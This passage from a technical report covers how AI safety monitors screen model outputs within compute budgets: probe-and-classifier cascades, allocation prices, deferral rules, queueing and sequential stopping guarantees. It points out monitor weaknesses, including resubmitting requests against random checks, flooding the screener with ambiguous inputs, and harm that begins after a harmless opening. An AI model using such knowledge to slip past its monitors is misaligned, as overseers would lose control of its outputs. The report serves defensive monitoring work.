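Compute falls by a factor of 0.433 / 0.055 = 7.9, in line with the reported eightfold reduction. Most of this comes from the probe, which uses less compute as the first stage. It would have cut total compute 4.3-fold with the escalation rate still at 10%, and the lower escalation rate contributes another factor of 1.8.

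The formula doesn't fit the step from the exchange classifier to the first cascade as well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction in computation to the updated second-stage classifier alone. The cascade should reduce computation by another factor of 2.3 (1 / 0.433), for a total factor of 6.9, but they report 5.4. Rounding or computation outside the two classifiers might explain the difference.

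The computation figures are relative to Anthropic's older classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, puts the cascade's additional computation at about 1% of Claude's own. This is plausible, since the original system added 23%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

The production-grade cascade refuses more queries than the version before it, about 0.050% compared with 0.036%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues highlight the improvement over the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers, which is a much easier comparison. But the two cascades' rates are hard to compare directly. The newer figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. The older one comes from the first week of a live deployment of a system built to guard a different model.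 The newer cascade did better than the older one in the red-team tests, which a later section covers.

The production-grade cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%, so the second stage releases about 109 of every 110 cases it receives. If the probe's flags had been final, Claude would have refused more than one in twenty queries.

### Three different savings

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report a 100-fold saving on a test dataset, where a probe and an external classifier together stopped more attacks than the external classifier alone. This saving is measured against a different baseline from the savings in production.

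| Saving | Compared with | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | The earlier two-stage cascade | Production traffic |
| 40-fold | The single exchange classifier, built on an older model | Production traffic |
| 100-fold | The current external classifier run on every case | Test dataset |

If the probe takes almost no computation, screening computation falls by a factor of about 1/e, where e is the escalation rate. A 100-fold reduction therefore implies that only about 1% of the computation for full screening remained. At the production escalation rate of 5.5%, the reduction would be about 18-fold. The escalation rate depends on the mix of cases and the probe's threshold, and an operator who requires high recall will choose a lower threshold than the one that appears to need the least computation on a test set.

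### Why the probe's score still counts after escalation

A simple cascade discards the first score once the second classifier has given its verdict. Anthropic's production-grade cascade combines the two raw scores instead:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × external classifier score

If the threshold for the final score were zero, a probe score of 3 would lead to a flag unless the external classifier's score was below about −3.7, so the external classifier can override the probe only when it is confident enough.

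Averaging helps when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose their scores have random errors with the same variance v and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then

v × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes 25% of the variance when ρ is 0.5 but only 5% when ρ is 0.9, and combining two classifiers that always make the same mistakes brings no improvement.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked recorded attacks. The probe and the small external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, though all were trained on the same kind of data. The probe may well respond to different signs of harm, because only it reads the monitored model's activations. Combining the probe with the small external classifier stopped clearly more attacks than using either alone. Combining two external classifiers helped much less and took more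 computation.

The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test set itself, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe, because equal weights worked almost as well. The production weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give a variance of v × (0.505 + 0.495ρ), almost the same as for a plain average.

Combining the scores doesn't remove the limit on recall, because the external classifier still sees only the cases that the probe escalates.

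### The Gemini cascade

Google's tests of probes on long prompts, described earlier, also included cascades that combined a probe with a version of Gemini prompted to act as a classifier (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These cascades used two thresholds and, unlike Anthropic's, didn't average the scores.

The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 8% of cases to it. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and cost roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. These results suggest that the cascade can be about as accurate as Flash at a small fraction of the cost. They don't establish that it is more accurate, because the uncertainty ranges are wide and most of them overlap.

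At 8% deferral, the formula puts the computation at about one twelfth, not one fiftieth. The 8% and one fiftieth figures are compatible if the deferred prompts needed only about a quarter of the average computation. This is possible because some of the harmless test prompts were close to a million tokens long, and the probe may have decided most of those itself. The two figures might also refer to slightly different thresholds.

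Deferring more cases to Flash reduced the error up to a point, then increased it. Deferring a case helps only if the second classifier is more likely than the first to be right about it. Flash helped with cases that scored in the middle of the probe's range. Further out, the probe was already reliable, and deferring replaced some of its correct verdicts with Flash's mistakes. When the probe defers every case, the cascade's error equals Flash's.

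Kramár and colleagues plotted this curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point is probably a little too optimistic. They argue that this isn't a problem because they varied only one parameter. An operator would have to choose thresholds using other data and might miss the best point.

The cascade with Flash as its second stage had a lower error at every cost than the one with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the calculation treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the two may be equally accurate, but even then there is no reason to pay for Pro.

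### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a cascade on the broader task of detecting conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Many of these conversations are legitimate, so a flag would lead to closer attention rather than a refusal.

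McKenzie and colleagues' probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The cascade ranks all conversations by probe score, sends the k% closest to the median to a language model, and averages the probe's and language model's scores for those cases. With k at 10, it sends those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. They used the median because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so 0.5 didn't reliably mark the most uncertain cases.

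They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a random low-stakes one. The cascade did better than either the probe or the language model alone with every language model they highlight except the strongest, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, whose performance it nearly matched with much less computation. A cascade that sent only 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B performed as well as that model did on its own. Adding a model with 1 billion weights improved on the probe's results, even though that model alone was worse than the probe. As with Anthropic's classifiers, this suggests that the probe and the language models make different mistakes.

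Escalating the middle of the ranking probably won't work for rare harms. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, the median output is an ordinary one. A cascade that escalates the middle 10% would then use the stronger classifier on harmless text and miss most of the suspicious outputs, which are near the top of the ranking. An operator would have to centre the escalated band on the decision threshold instead.

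The probe would also perform poorly as the final classifier. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a first stage can tolerate false alarm rates of 20–40%, where the probe's recall is much higher. But if high-stakes conversations are rare, the first stage would then pass on at least 20–40% of all traffic, which limits the saving to between 2.5-fold and fivefold.

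Their hand-written examples include a typical false alarm. A user asks whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the probe classifies the question as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". Without that word, the score falls below the threshold. A second classifier that accounts for the question's meaning could correct such mistakes with little extra compute, as long as there aren't too many of them.

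### Staged safeguards in current products

Anthropic appears to have extended the design from weapons to cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, the cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5 run a probe on all traffic and escalate flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. This account is second-hand and doesn't include the escalation rate or the compute required. At Google, Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now used to protect Gemini against cyber misuse. This confirms that Google uses probes, but not that it uses the full cascade.

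OpenAI has used a first stage that filters by topic, while Anthropic's first stage detects harmful exchanges directly. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote, describes a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that takes more compute determines whether it is harmful.

Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so a first stage that filters by topic can have very high recall, which sets the upper limit for the whole cascade. But it also escalates harmless questions on the topic, such as biology students' homework, so its escalation rate can't fall much below the topic's share of traffic. This is acceptable for a narrow subject that few users ask about. It would work less well for cybersecurity, where harmful requests resemble ordinary programming questions and a topical filter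 might escalate a large share of all coding traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that classifiers in production add protection beyond the model's own refusals. It also describes a monitor for the model's own misaligned behaviour, which covers all tool use in the external deployment and has a "significant compute cost". A cascade can also provide full coverage, because its first stage checks every case. But if a model can take harmful actions without a user's request, the operator can't rely on a filter for suspicious topics or users to choose which cases go to the stronger classifier.

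## Dividing a fixed compute budget among many outputs

A cascade's thresholds determine how much computation it uses. But an operator often has a fixed amount of computation, such as 10,000 runs of the stronger classifier per day, and must choose which outputs to use it on.

### One price for every check

Let v_i be the value of checking output i, meaning how much the check reduces the expected loss from wrong verdicts, and let c_i be the computation it takes. Set x_i to 1 if the operator checks the output and to 0 otherwise. With a total budget B, the operator wants to maximise

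v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_n x_n

while c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_n x_n stays at or below B. The standard method replaces this limit with a price λ per unit of computation, called a Lagrange multiplier. The operator then maximises the value of the checks minus their cost at that price:

(v₁ − λc₁)x₁ + (v₂ − λc₂)x₂ + … + (v_n − λc_n)x_n

Each output now has its own term, so the operator can decide about each one separately. A check adds to the total only if v_i exceeds λc_i, which gives the rule

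check output i if v_i / c_i > λ

With λ at zero, the operator runs every check that has any value. The operator then raises λ, which removes the checks with the least value per unit of computation first, until the rest fit the budget. No other selection that uses the same amount of computation has a higher total value, because it would have to replace checks worth more than λ per unit of computation with checks worth less.

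Dividing each output's risk by the computation needed to check it can change the order of checks a lot. Suppose that computation is proportional to the length of the text. A 50,000-token agent transcript with a 60% risk of harm then has 0.012 expected harmful cases per 1,000 tokens, while a 1,000-token answer with a 3% risk has 0.03, so the answer is checked first.

### A million outputs and 10,000 checks

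In the following invented example, a low-compute classifier has sorted a day's outputs into three bands. Every check uses the same amount of compute, and the stronger classifier makes no mistakes.

| Band | Outputs | Share harmful | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Low | 979,000 | 0.01% | 98 |

Checking 10,000 outputs at random would find about 13 of the 1,298 harmful ones. If the operator releases every unchecked output, the value of a check is the probability that it finds harm, so the operator checks the top band first. The 1,000 checks there find 600 harmful outputs, and the remaining 9,000 checks find 270 in the middle band. Together they find 870, or 67% of the harmful outputs, without blocking any harmless ones.

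The operator could also block the top band outright and spend all 10,000 checks on the middle band. This stops 600 + 300 = 900 harmful outputs but also blocks 400 harmless ones. Moving 1,000 checks from the top band to the middle band catches 30 more harmful outputs, with about 13 harmless outputs blocked for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a later section covers.

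Here λ is 0.03, because one more check would find 0.03 harmful outputs on average. It stays at 0.03 until the budget reaches 21,000 checks, enough to cover both upper bands and the 1,200 harmful outputs in them. Then λ falls to 0.0001, and finding the last 98 harmful outputs would take another 979,000 checks.

Kramár and colleagues find the thresholds of their Gemini cascade by applying the same rule in reverse. They start by sending every case to the language model, then step by step return cases to the probe from whichever end of its range adds less error per call saved. The best setting defers about 3% of cases according to their appendix, but 8% according to the main text. The lower figure fits the reported fiftyfold saving better. If the budget falls between two settings, the operator can choose between them at random for each case. In the example, the operator would check a random 45%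 of the middle band. But random selection lets an attacker resubmit a request until it gets a favourable verdict, so Kramár and colleagues consider fixed thresholds safer.

### Why doubt is an imperfect guide

If the stronger classifier can be wrong, the value of a check depends on both classifiers. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that when all errors count equally, the best rule is to escalate a case if

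P(stronger classifier is right) − P(first classifier is right) > c

where c is the price of a check. Many cascades look only at the first classifier's confidence, because learning the other classifier's confidence would mean running it. The invented cases below show what this can miss.

| Output | First classifier right | Stronger classifier right | Gain from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security script with an unclear purpose | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
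| Slang that neither classifier knows | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Drug recipe in code words | 80% | 97% | 17 points |

If the budget allows two checks, a confidence-based rule would select the script and the slang. Checking the script and the recipe would be better, even though the first classifier's confidence on the recipe is fairly high.

Deferring the least confident cases to a stronger classifier works well if those cases also gain the most from it. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that they do when the stronger classifier is equally reliable on every case. Deferral by confidence can fail when the stronger classifier is a specialist. In one experiment, the researchers paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures but few of the others. Deferral by confidence sent the larger classifier non-dog pictures, which it classified badly. When the larger classifier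 had been trained on all the pictures, also taking its confidence into account brought almost no improvement.

Random errors in the labels also made confidence less useful for deciding what to escalate, because some cases were uncertain for both classifiers and escalating them wasted the budget. The same probably happens in screening when even human reviewers disagree about whether an output is harmful. A third problem arose when the mix of classes changed between training and testing. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain from escalating a case, using the first classifier's probabilities. It helped in all three situations, but one version overfitted its training data and failed on new images. All their experiments used images.

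Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to safety monitoring in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*. They train a second activation probe to predict how much more probability the stronger classifier will give to the correct label than the first probe does, and escalate a conversation when this prediction exceeds a threshold. They compared this approach with McKenzie and colleagues' method, which escalates the cases nearest the median, on four of that study's datasets of high- and low-stakes conversations.

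With an escalation budget of 35% and Gemma 3 27B as the stronger classifier, the new method raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8. In one case, the probe correctly scored a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, at 0.051. The old method escalated the report because its score was close to the median, and Gemma then misclassified it as high-stakes. This is partly a fault of the median rule, since 0.051 isn't a doubtful score in itself.

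Pona and colleagues also tried a Llama model with 1 billion weights as the "stronger" classifier, although it was worse than the probe on average. Their method still found conversations where Llama helped, and it escalated only about 35% of conversations even when the budget allowed 80%. Leaving the rest of the budget unused was right, for the same reason as in the Gemini cascade. But the method's predictions were far from precise. With Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and true gain was only 0.33. The datasets are also balanced, so the improvements may differ when harm is rare.

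Sometimes a check that uses more compute doesn't help on any case. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared classifiers that write out their reasoning with otherwise similar ones that give only a verdict. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and omitting it cut computation about a hundredfold. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. The result complicates the case for *AdaGuard* (2026), a classifier that reasons only about the policies it expects to be hard to apply. Its stated aim is to match the accuracy of reasoning about every policy, but if reasoning adds nothing, a classifier that never reasons would match it too. An operator should therefore measure how much a compute-heavy check helps before deciding how to divide a budget for it.

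### Combining monitors with different costs

So far, the budget has covered only the checks, but acting on a flag also costs money, especially if a person reviews it. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors*, a post explaining a method from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, divides one budget between checks and audits. It uses a nearly free probe, an external monitor that costs $1 per output and an audit that costs $20. The goal is to audit as many harmful outputs as possible while spending an average of no more than $1 per harmless output.

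For any combination of monitor scores s, the likelihood ratio is

LR(s) = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, auditing everything above a threshold on this ratio gives the highest recall for any given false alarm rate. The reasoning is the same as for λ. Suppose one range of scores contains 2% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones, while another contains 1% of each. Auditing either range uses about the same amount of the budget, because nearly all outputs are harmless, but auditing the first adds twice as much recall.

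In the best policy, the external monitor runs only when the probe's score is between −0.01 and 2.18. This happens for 19.6% of harmless outputs and costs $0.196 on average. The remaining $0.804 pays for audits of about 4% of harmless outputs:

0.804 / 20 ≈ 0.04

With this budget, the threshold is a log likelihood ratio of −0.32 (a ratio of about 0.73), and the policy audits 93.7% of harmful outputs. Without the external monitor, the operator could have audited 5% of harmless outputs instead of 4%. The monitor is therefore worth using only if it raises the share of harmful outputs audited by more than that extra percentage point would.

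The lemma doesn't determine when to run the external monitor, so the post tries many pairs of probe thresholds, calculates the remaining audit budget for each, and keeps the pair with the highest recall. This is practical for two to four monitors, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors.

The 93.7% recall comes from the same data used to estimate the likelihood ratios, so recall on new outputs may be lower. A commenter on the post also objected that noisy estimates can make the policy audit an output but skip one with higher scores. Smoothing the estimates fixed this and lowered recall only from 93.79% to 93.19%. The budget also counts only harmless outputs. If 1% of outputs were harmful, auditing them would add about $0.19 per output, so many attacks at once could cause considerable overspending.

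### When the traffic is unknown

In live traffic, the operator has to decide about each output before seeing the rest. Suppose the million outputs in the earlier example arrive evenly over 24 hours, and the operator checks everything in the top two bands as it arrives. The 10,000 checks run out after 11.4 hours and cover 571 harmful outputs instead of 870.

A better method is to adjust the price as the day goes on. After each minute, the operator updates

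λ ← max(0, λ + η × (checks used − checks allowed))

where η sets the size of the steps. *TriRoute* (2026) uses a rule of this form to keep a language model within several resource limits during training. In the example, the operator can afford about 7 checks per minute. While λ is below 0.03, both upper bands qualify and use about 15, so the price rises. Above 0.03, only the top band qualifies, using fewer than one, and the price falls. It therefore hovers around 0.03. The operator ends up checking the whole top band and about 45% of the middle band, and reaches about 870 harmful outputs without a traffic forecast.

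*Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) applies similar prices to live requests, with a separate price for each resource. Comparing a request's value with these prices is much faster than solving the whole allocation problem again, which matters when decisions must be made in milliseconds. If such a controller is used for screening, a surge of suspicious outputs raises the price and reduces scrutiny, even if the surge is a real attack, so the operator may want to keep some capacity in reserve.

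The compute a check needs can also be unknown in advance, for example when the stronger classifier writes out its reasoning. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns tasks to language models until its money runs out. One very long answer can use up the remaining budget and leave none for later tasks. The method therefore values each call using a cautious estimate of its cost instead of the average. At the tightest budgets, it solved more than twice as many mathematics and science problems as the best alternative they tested. It assumes that the program learns after each call whether the answer was right, which a screening system usually doesn't.

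If an operator releases an output after only a low-compute check, nobody may ever label it, so the system can't use it to correct its estimates for similar outputs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a language model that can pass questions to human experts. Its algorithm assumes the model's accuracy is low until it has enough expert answers to show otherwise. On medical questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, using that confidence as the accuracy estimate led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as a variant of the algorithm. On two mathematics datasets with more informative confidence scores, the simple approach was competitive.

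Another safeguard is to spend part of the budget on random checks. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in AI evaluation systems, gives every case a minimum chance of a check by the stronger judge and raises that chance as evidence of a problem builds up. The weaker judge's score doesn't trigger the increase, because that judge may not detect the change. In the million-output example, moving 1,000 checks from the middle band to random low-band outputs would miss about 30 harmful cases in the middle band and probably find none in the low band. But if 1% of the low band were harmful instead of 0.01%, the sample would contain about ten harmful outputs, revealing that the weaker classifier was missing thousands.

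### Queues and deadlines

A system can stay within its daily budget and still be too slow at busy times. In a simple model, one processor checks escalated outputs in order of arrival. Outputs arrive independently at random, and checking times follow an exponential distribution. S is the average time for a check, and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the processor is busy.

If an arriving output finds N others in the system on average, its mean time there is W = (N + 1)S, because it has to wait for theirs and then for its own check. N also equals the arrival rate times W, a general result called Little's law. Since the arrival rate times S is ρ, substituting gives W = ρW + S, or

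W = S / (1 − ρ)

At a utilisation of 0.45, the mean time per check is 1.8 service times. If the escalation rate doubles, utilisation rises to 0.90 and the mean time rises to 10 service times, about 5.5 times as long.

Higher utilisation also makes more checks miss their deadlines. In this model, the share of outputs still in the system after time t is e^(−t/W). With a service time of 0.1 seconds and a deadline of 0.5 seconds, about 6% of checks finish late at the lower utilisation and 61% at the higher one. Real systems won't match these figures exactly. If every check took the same time, the mean time in the system at 0.90 utilisation would be 5.5 service times instead of 10, while more irregular arrivals would make it longer.

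During a burst that pushes utilisation above 1, the queue keeps growing. If 12 outputs arrive per second and the processor can check 10, a backlog of 120 builds up in one minute, and the last arrival waits about 12 seconds. Users can deliberately cause such bursts by submitting inputs made to look ambiguous, which raise the escalation rate and the compute needed for screening.

The penalty for running a check should therefore rise with the length of the queue, and Saketos and colleagues show that it does under the best policy. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. By their formula, clearing a queue of one case adds up to a waiting penalty of about 0.09, while adding an eighth case to a queue of seven raises the total by about 0.69. A doubtful answer may therefore be worth checking when the queue is empty but not when it is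 nearly full.

A screening system can also reduce delay without changing which cases it checks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that aims to complete 90% of classifier calls in under 100 milliseconds. About 93% of the tokens in each call are fixed instructions, so the system processes them once and reuses the result. The system also keeps oversized inputs from taking capacity from other traffic.

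### When the budget runs out

An operator needs a policy for outputs that should be checked but can't be. In the first-come example, about 524 top-band and 10,476 middle-band outputs arrive after the 10,000 checks have run out. The table compares four ways to handle these outputs and omits the low band.

| Policy | Harmful released | Harmless blocked | Harmless held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything unchecked | 629 | 0 | 0 |
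| Hold everything for the next day | 0 | 0 | 10,371 |
| Use the cheap verdict: block the top band, release the middle | 314 | 210 | 0 |
| Hold the top band, release the middle | 314 | 0 | 210 |

Releasing everything lets through hundreds of outputs that were more likely harmful than not. Holding everything avoids this on the first day, but the 11,000 held outputs would exceed the next day's entire budget, so the backlog would keep growing. Holding works well only when the shortage is temporary and the outputs can wait. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the queue has room for only eight cases, and when the queue is full, the system has to give the automatic answer.

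Relying on the first classifier's verdict works immediately and releases half as many harmful outputs as no screening, but no later check corrects its mistakes. Holding only the top band avoids blocking the harmless outputs in that band and uses 524 of the next day's 10,000 checks. In a live conversation, holding has little advantage over blocking, because a day's delay is effectively a refusal.

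The operator should choose the fallback in advance, since there is no time to weigh the options when a deadline arrives. *GAR* (2026), which assigns requests to language models under a limit on carbon emissions, has a fallback rule for when no model meets all its requirements. It selects the model that misses them by the least, giving accuracy priority over speed. A screening system with the same priority would hold an output past its deadline rather than release it on a verdict known to be unreliable.

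## Stopping rules and their error guarantees

How much an operator can trust an early alarm depends on how often the rule that raised it is wrong. When a monitor checks an output hundreds of times, the error rate of a single check is a poor guide to the error rate of the whole rule.

### Repeated looks

The first section's figure of 39% assumes 500 independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If all 500 scores rose and fell together, the monitor would in effect check once, and the rate would stay at 0.1%. If the scores were identical within blocks of 25 tokens but independent between blocks, there would be 20 separate checks and a rate of about 2%. The rate would be highest, at 50%, if the false alarms never coincided, so that each check flagged a different 0.1% of harmless outputs. A 0.1% rate per check can therefore produce any overall rate from 0.1% to 50%.

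An operator could divide the overall target by the number of checks, so a target of 0.1% spread over 500 checks leaves 0.0002% per check. This works however the scores depend on one another. But when neighbouring scores are nearly identical, the threshold is much stricter than it needs to be, which lowers recall. The operator also has to plan for the longest possible output, since the actual length isn't known in advance.

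*Who Drifted* measures false alarms in monitors of AI evaluation systems. Its example of default industry practice, an ordinary significance test repeated on a moving window of recent results, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

### Wald's two boundaries

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one item at a time, the sequential probability ratio test. Let p_h(a) be the probability that a token of a harmful output gets the score a, and p_s(a) the probability for a harmless (safe) output. The test adds up the logarithms of their ratios:

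L_t = log(p_h(a₁) / p_s(a₁)) + … + log(p_h(a_t) / p_s(a_t))

The monitor flags the output when L_t reaches an upper boundary, releases it when L_t falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next token. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's boundaries are

upper = log((1 − β) / α)

lower = log(β / (1 − α))

For a 0.1% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the thresholds are log 950 ≈ 6.86 and log 0.05005 ≈ −2.99. The upper threshold limits false alarms because any sequence of scores that reaches it is at least 950 times as probable in a harmful output as in a harmless one. About 95% of harmful outputs reach it, so at most about 0.95 / 950 = 0.1% of harmless ones do.

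Suppose each check returns "high" or "low", and 60% of checks on harmful outputs return "high", compared with 20% on harmless ones. A high score then adds log(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 1.10 to the running total, and a low one adds log(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ −0.69. Seven high scores in a row bring the total to 7.69 and raise an alarm, while five low ones bring it to −3.47 and release the output. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 17 checks on average for a harmful output and 9 for a harmless one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer on average, provided the scores are independent and both distributions are known.

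Token scores meet neither condition. If one phrase determines the scores of seven neighbouring tokens, so that they are all high or all low, the test counts the same evidence seven times. In the example, 20% of harmless outputs would then begin with seven high scores and trigger an alarm, 200 times the intended rate.

The lower boundary causes a different problem. Wald's test assumes that a harmful output scores as harmful from the first token, but many harmful outputs open harmlessly. During a long opening, the scores look like those of a harmless output, and the test almost always releases the text before the harm begins. A streaming monitor can drop the lower boundary and keep checking until the output ends. Even then, a harmless opening dilutes the evidence, as it does in a plain mean. Fifty harmless tokens lower L_t by about 17 on average, so an alarm takes about 62 harmful tokens instead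 of 18.

### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Without logarithms, Wald's sum becomes a product. In the example, a high score multiplies the evidence by 3 and a low one halves it. On a harmless output the average multiplier is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

On harmless outputs, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, can't become negative, and doesn't grow on average. Statisticians call a quantity an e-process if its expected value on harmless outputs is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the scores.

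Ville's inequality (1939) uses this property to guarantee that the probability of an e-process ever reaching 1/α on a harmless output is at most α, however long the output is and however often the monitor checks it. For example, suppose the monitor stops as soon as the e-process reaches 1,000. If more than 0.1% of harmless outputs got that far, the average value at stopping would be above 1, which the property rules out.

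*Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies this rule to a stream of tokens to detect watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-written. In *Who Drifted*, an e-process stayed within its false alarm limit on the same data where the repeated significance test failed, and it needed no calibration data. A classical detector with a properly calibrated threshold also had few false alarms, but it caught one subtle change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

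Harm scores are more difficult because nobody knows their exact distribution in harmless outputs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, deal with this for AI agents. After each action, a verifier (a model that scores the agent's work so far) judges how likely the agent is to succeed, and the monitor tries to stop attempts that will end in a wrong answer. Failed attempts take the place of harmful outputs here. The evidence after t steps is

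M_t = p(s₁, …, s_t | failure) / p(s₁, …, s_t | success)

This ratio compares whole sequences, so the scores may depend on each other in any way. To estimate it, Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step number, which reads the scores so far and returns a probability of failure g. If a share π of all attempts fail, Bayes' rule gives

M_t = g / (1 − g) × (1 − π) / π

If 20% of attempts fail and the classifier puts the probability of failure at 80%, the evidence is 4 × 4 = 16. If the probabilities were exact, no other e-process would have a logarithm that grows faster on average on failed attempts.

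When the probabilities are estimated, M_t may not be a martingale, and the false alarm rate at Ville's threshold of 1/α can exceed α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold on calibration data. They record the highest value of M_t in each successful attempt and choose a threshold that only a few of these maxima exceed. The false alarm rate is then at most α, with a chosen confidence of 1 − δ.

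The method, called e-valuator, was tested on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions. The table shows the results for one of these datasets, HotpotQA, with a target false alarm rate of 40%.

| Evidence | Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | Target used directly as the cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio | A variant of Ville's | 41% | 84% |
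| Estimated ratio (e-valuator) | Set on calibration data | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score | Set on calibration data | 12% | 36% |

The e-valuator had the best recall among the methods that met the target. But the last two rows differ widely in both false alarm rate and recall, so comparing them doesn't show how much the ratio adds at an equal false alarm rate. The last method's false alarm rate was less than a third of what the target allowed, possibly because the verifier gave many attempts the same score and a slightly more lenient threshold would have flagged all of them at once. A 40% target is also of little use for screening, because it would let the monitor interrupt two in five harmless answers.

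### Calibrating on whole outputs

The e-valuator's threshold method also works with any running score in place of the ratio. To build the calibration set, the operator runs the monitor over n harmless outputs and records the highest running score for each. An output triggers an alarm only if its highest score reaches θ, so counting the outputs that reach θ accounts for repeated looks and the dependence between them.

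Conformal risk control is a general method for choosing θ from such data. For a target false alarm rate ε, the operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

(number of calibration outputs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 counts the next output as a possible false alarm. With 199 harmless outputs and a target of 5%, the monitor may flag at most 9 of them, since (9 + 1) / 200 = 0.05. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If the new output is harmless and comes from the same source as the other 199, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The monitor flags it only if that score ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 5%.

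For a target of 0.05%, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's production-grade cascade refuses, 1 / (n + 1) alone must be at most 0.0005, so the operator needs at least 1,999 harmless outputs even if the monitor flags none of them.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 9 of 199 flagged, the true false alarm rate is above 5% for about 46% of such sets, typically by a point or two. An operator who wants more certainty can ask that the rate stay below the target for all but a share δ of calibration sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the monitor may then flag at most F calibration outputs, where F is the largest number for which

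P(at most F successes in n trials with success probability ε) ≤ δ

The table compares the two guarantees, with δ at 5%.

| Target false alarm rate | Harmless calibration outputs | Flags allowed, guarantee on average | Flags allowed, guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 199 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 1 | 0 |

Calibration has to use the monitor exactly as it will run in deployment. If the operator calibrates with one check per sentence but deploys with one per token, the recorded maxima will be too low. The method also accounts for repeated checks only within one output. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per output, a user who receives 1,000 harmless answers has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

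The same method can limit missed harm. The operator calibrates on harmful outputs and picks the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. A target of 1% missed harm requires at least 99 harmful examples. A single threshold determines both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so if the classifier separates harmful from harmless outputs poorly, guaranteeing a low miss rate causes many false alarms.

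The usefulness of an error guarantee depends on what the error rate measures as well as how low it is. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. It limits how many harmful actions go ahead automatically, as a share of all actions, not just harmful ones. If only 0.5% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, a 1% limit allows all of the harmful ones, given enough calibration data. Limiting the share of harmful outputs that get through avoids this problem, but requires enough labelled harmful examples.

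### One threshold against the e-valuator

Both Sadhuka's method and the simple threshold can meet a false alarm target, so the choice between them depends on recall and speed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same scores and calibration data. Its scores measure safety, so its simple monitor raises an alarm when a score is low. In this report, higher scores mean less safe outputs, so the same monitor flags an output the first time s_t ≥ θ.

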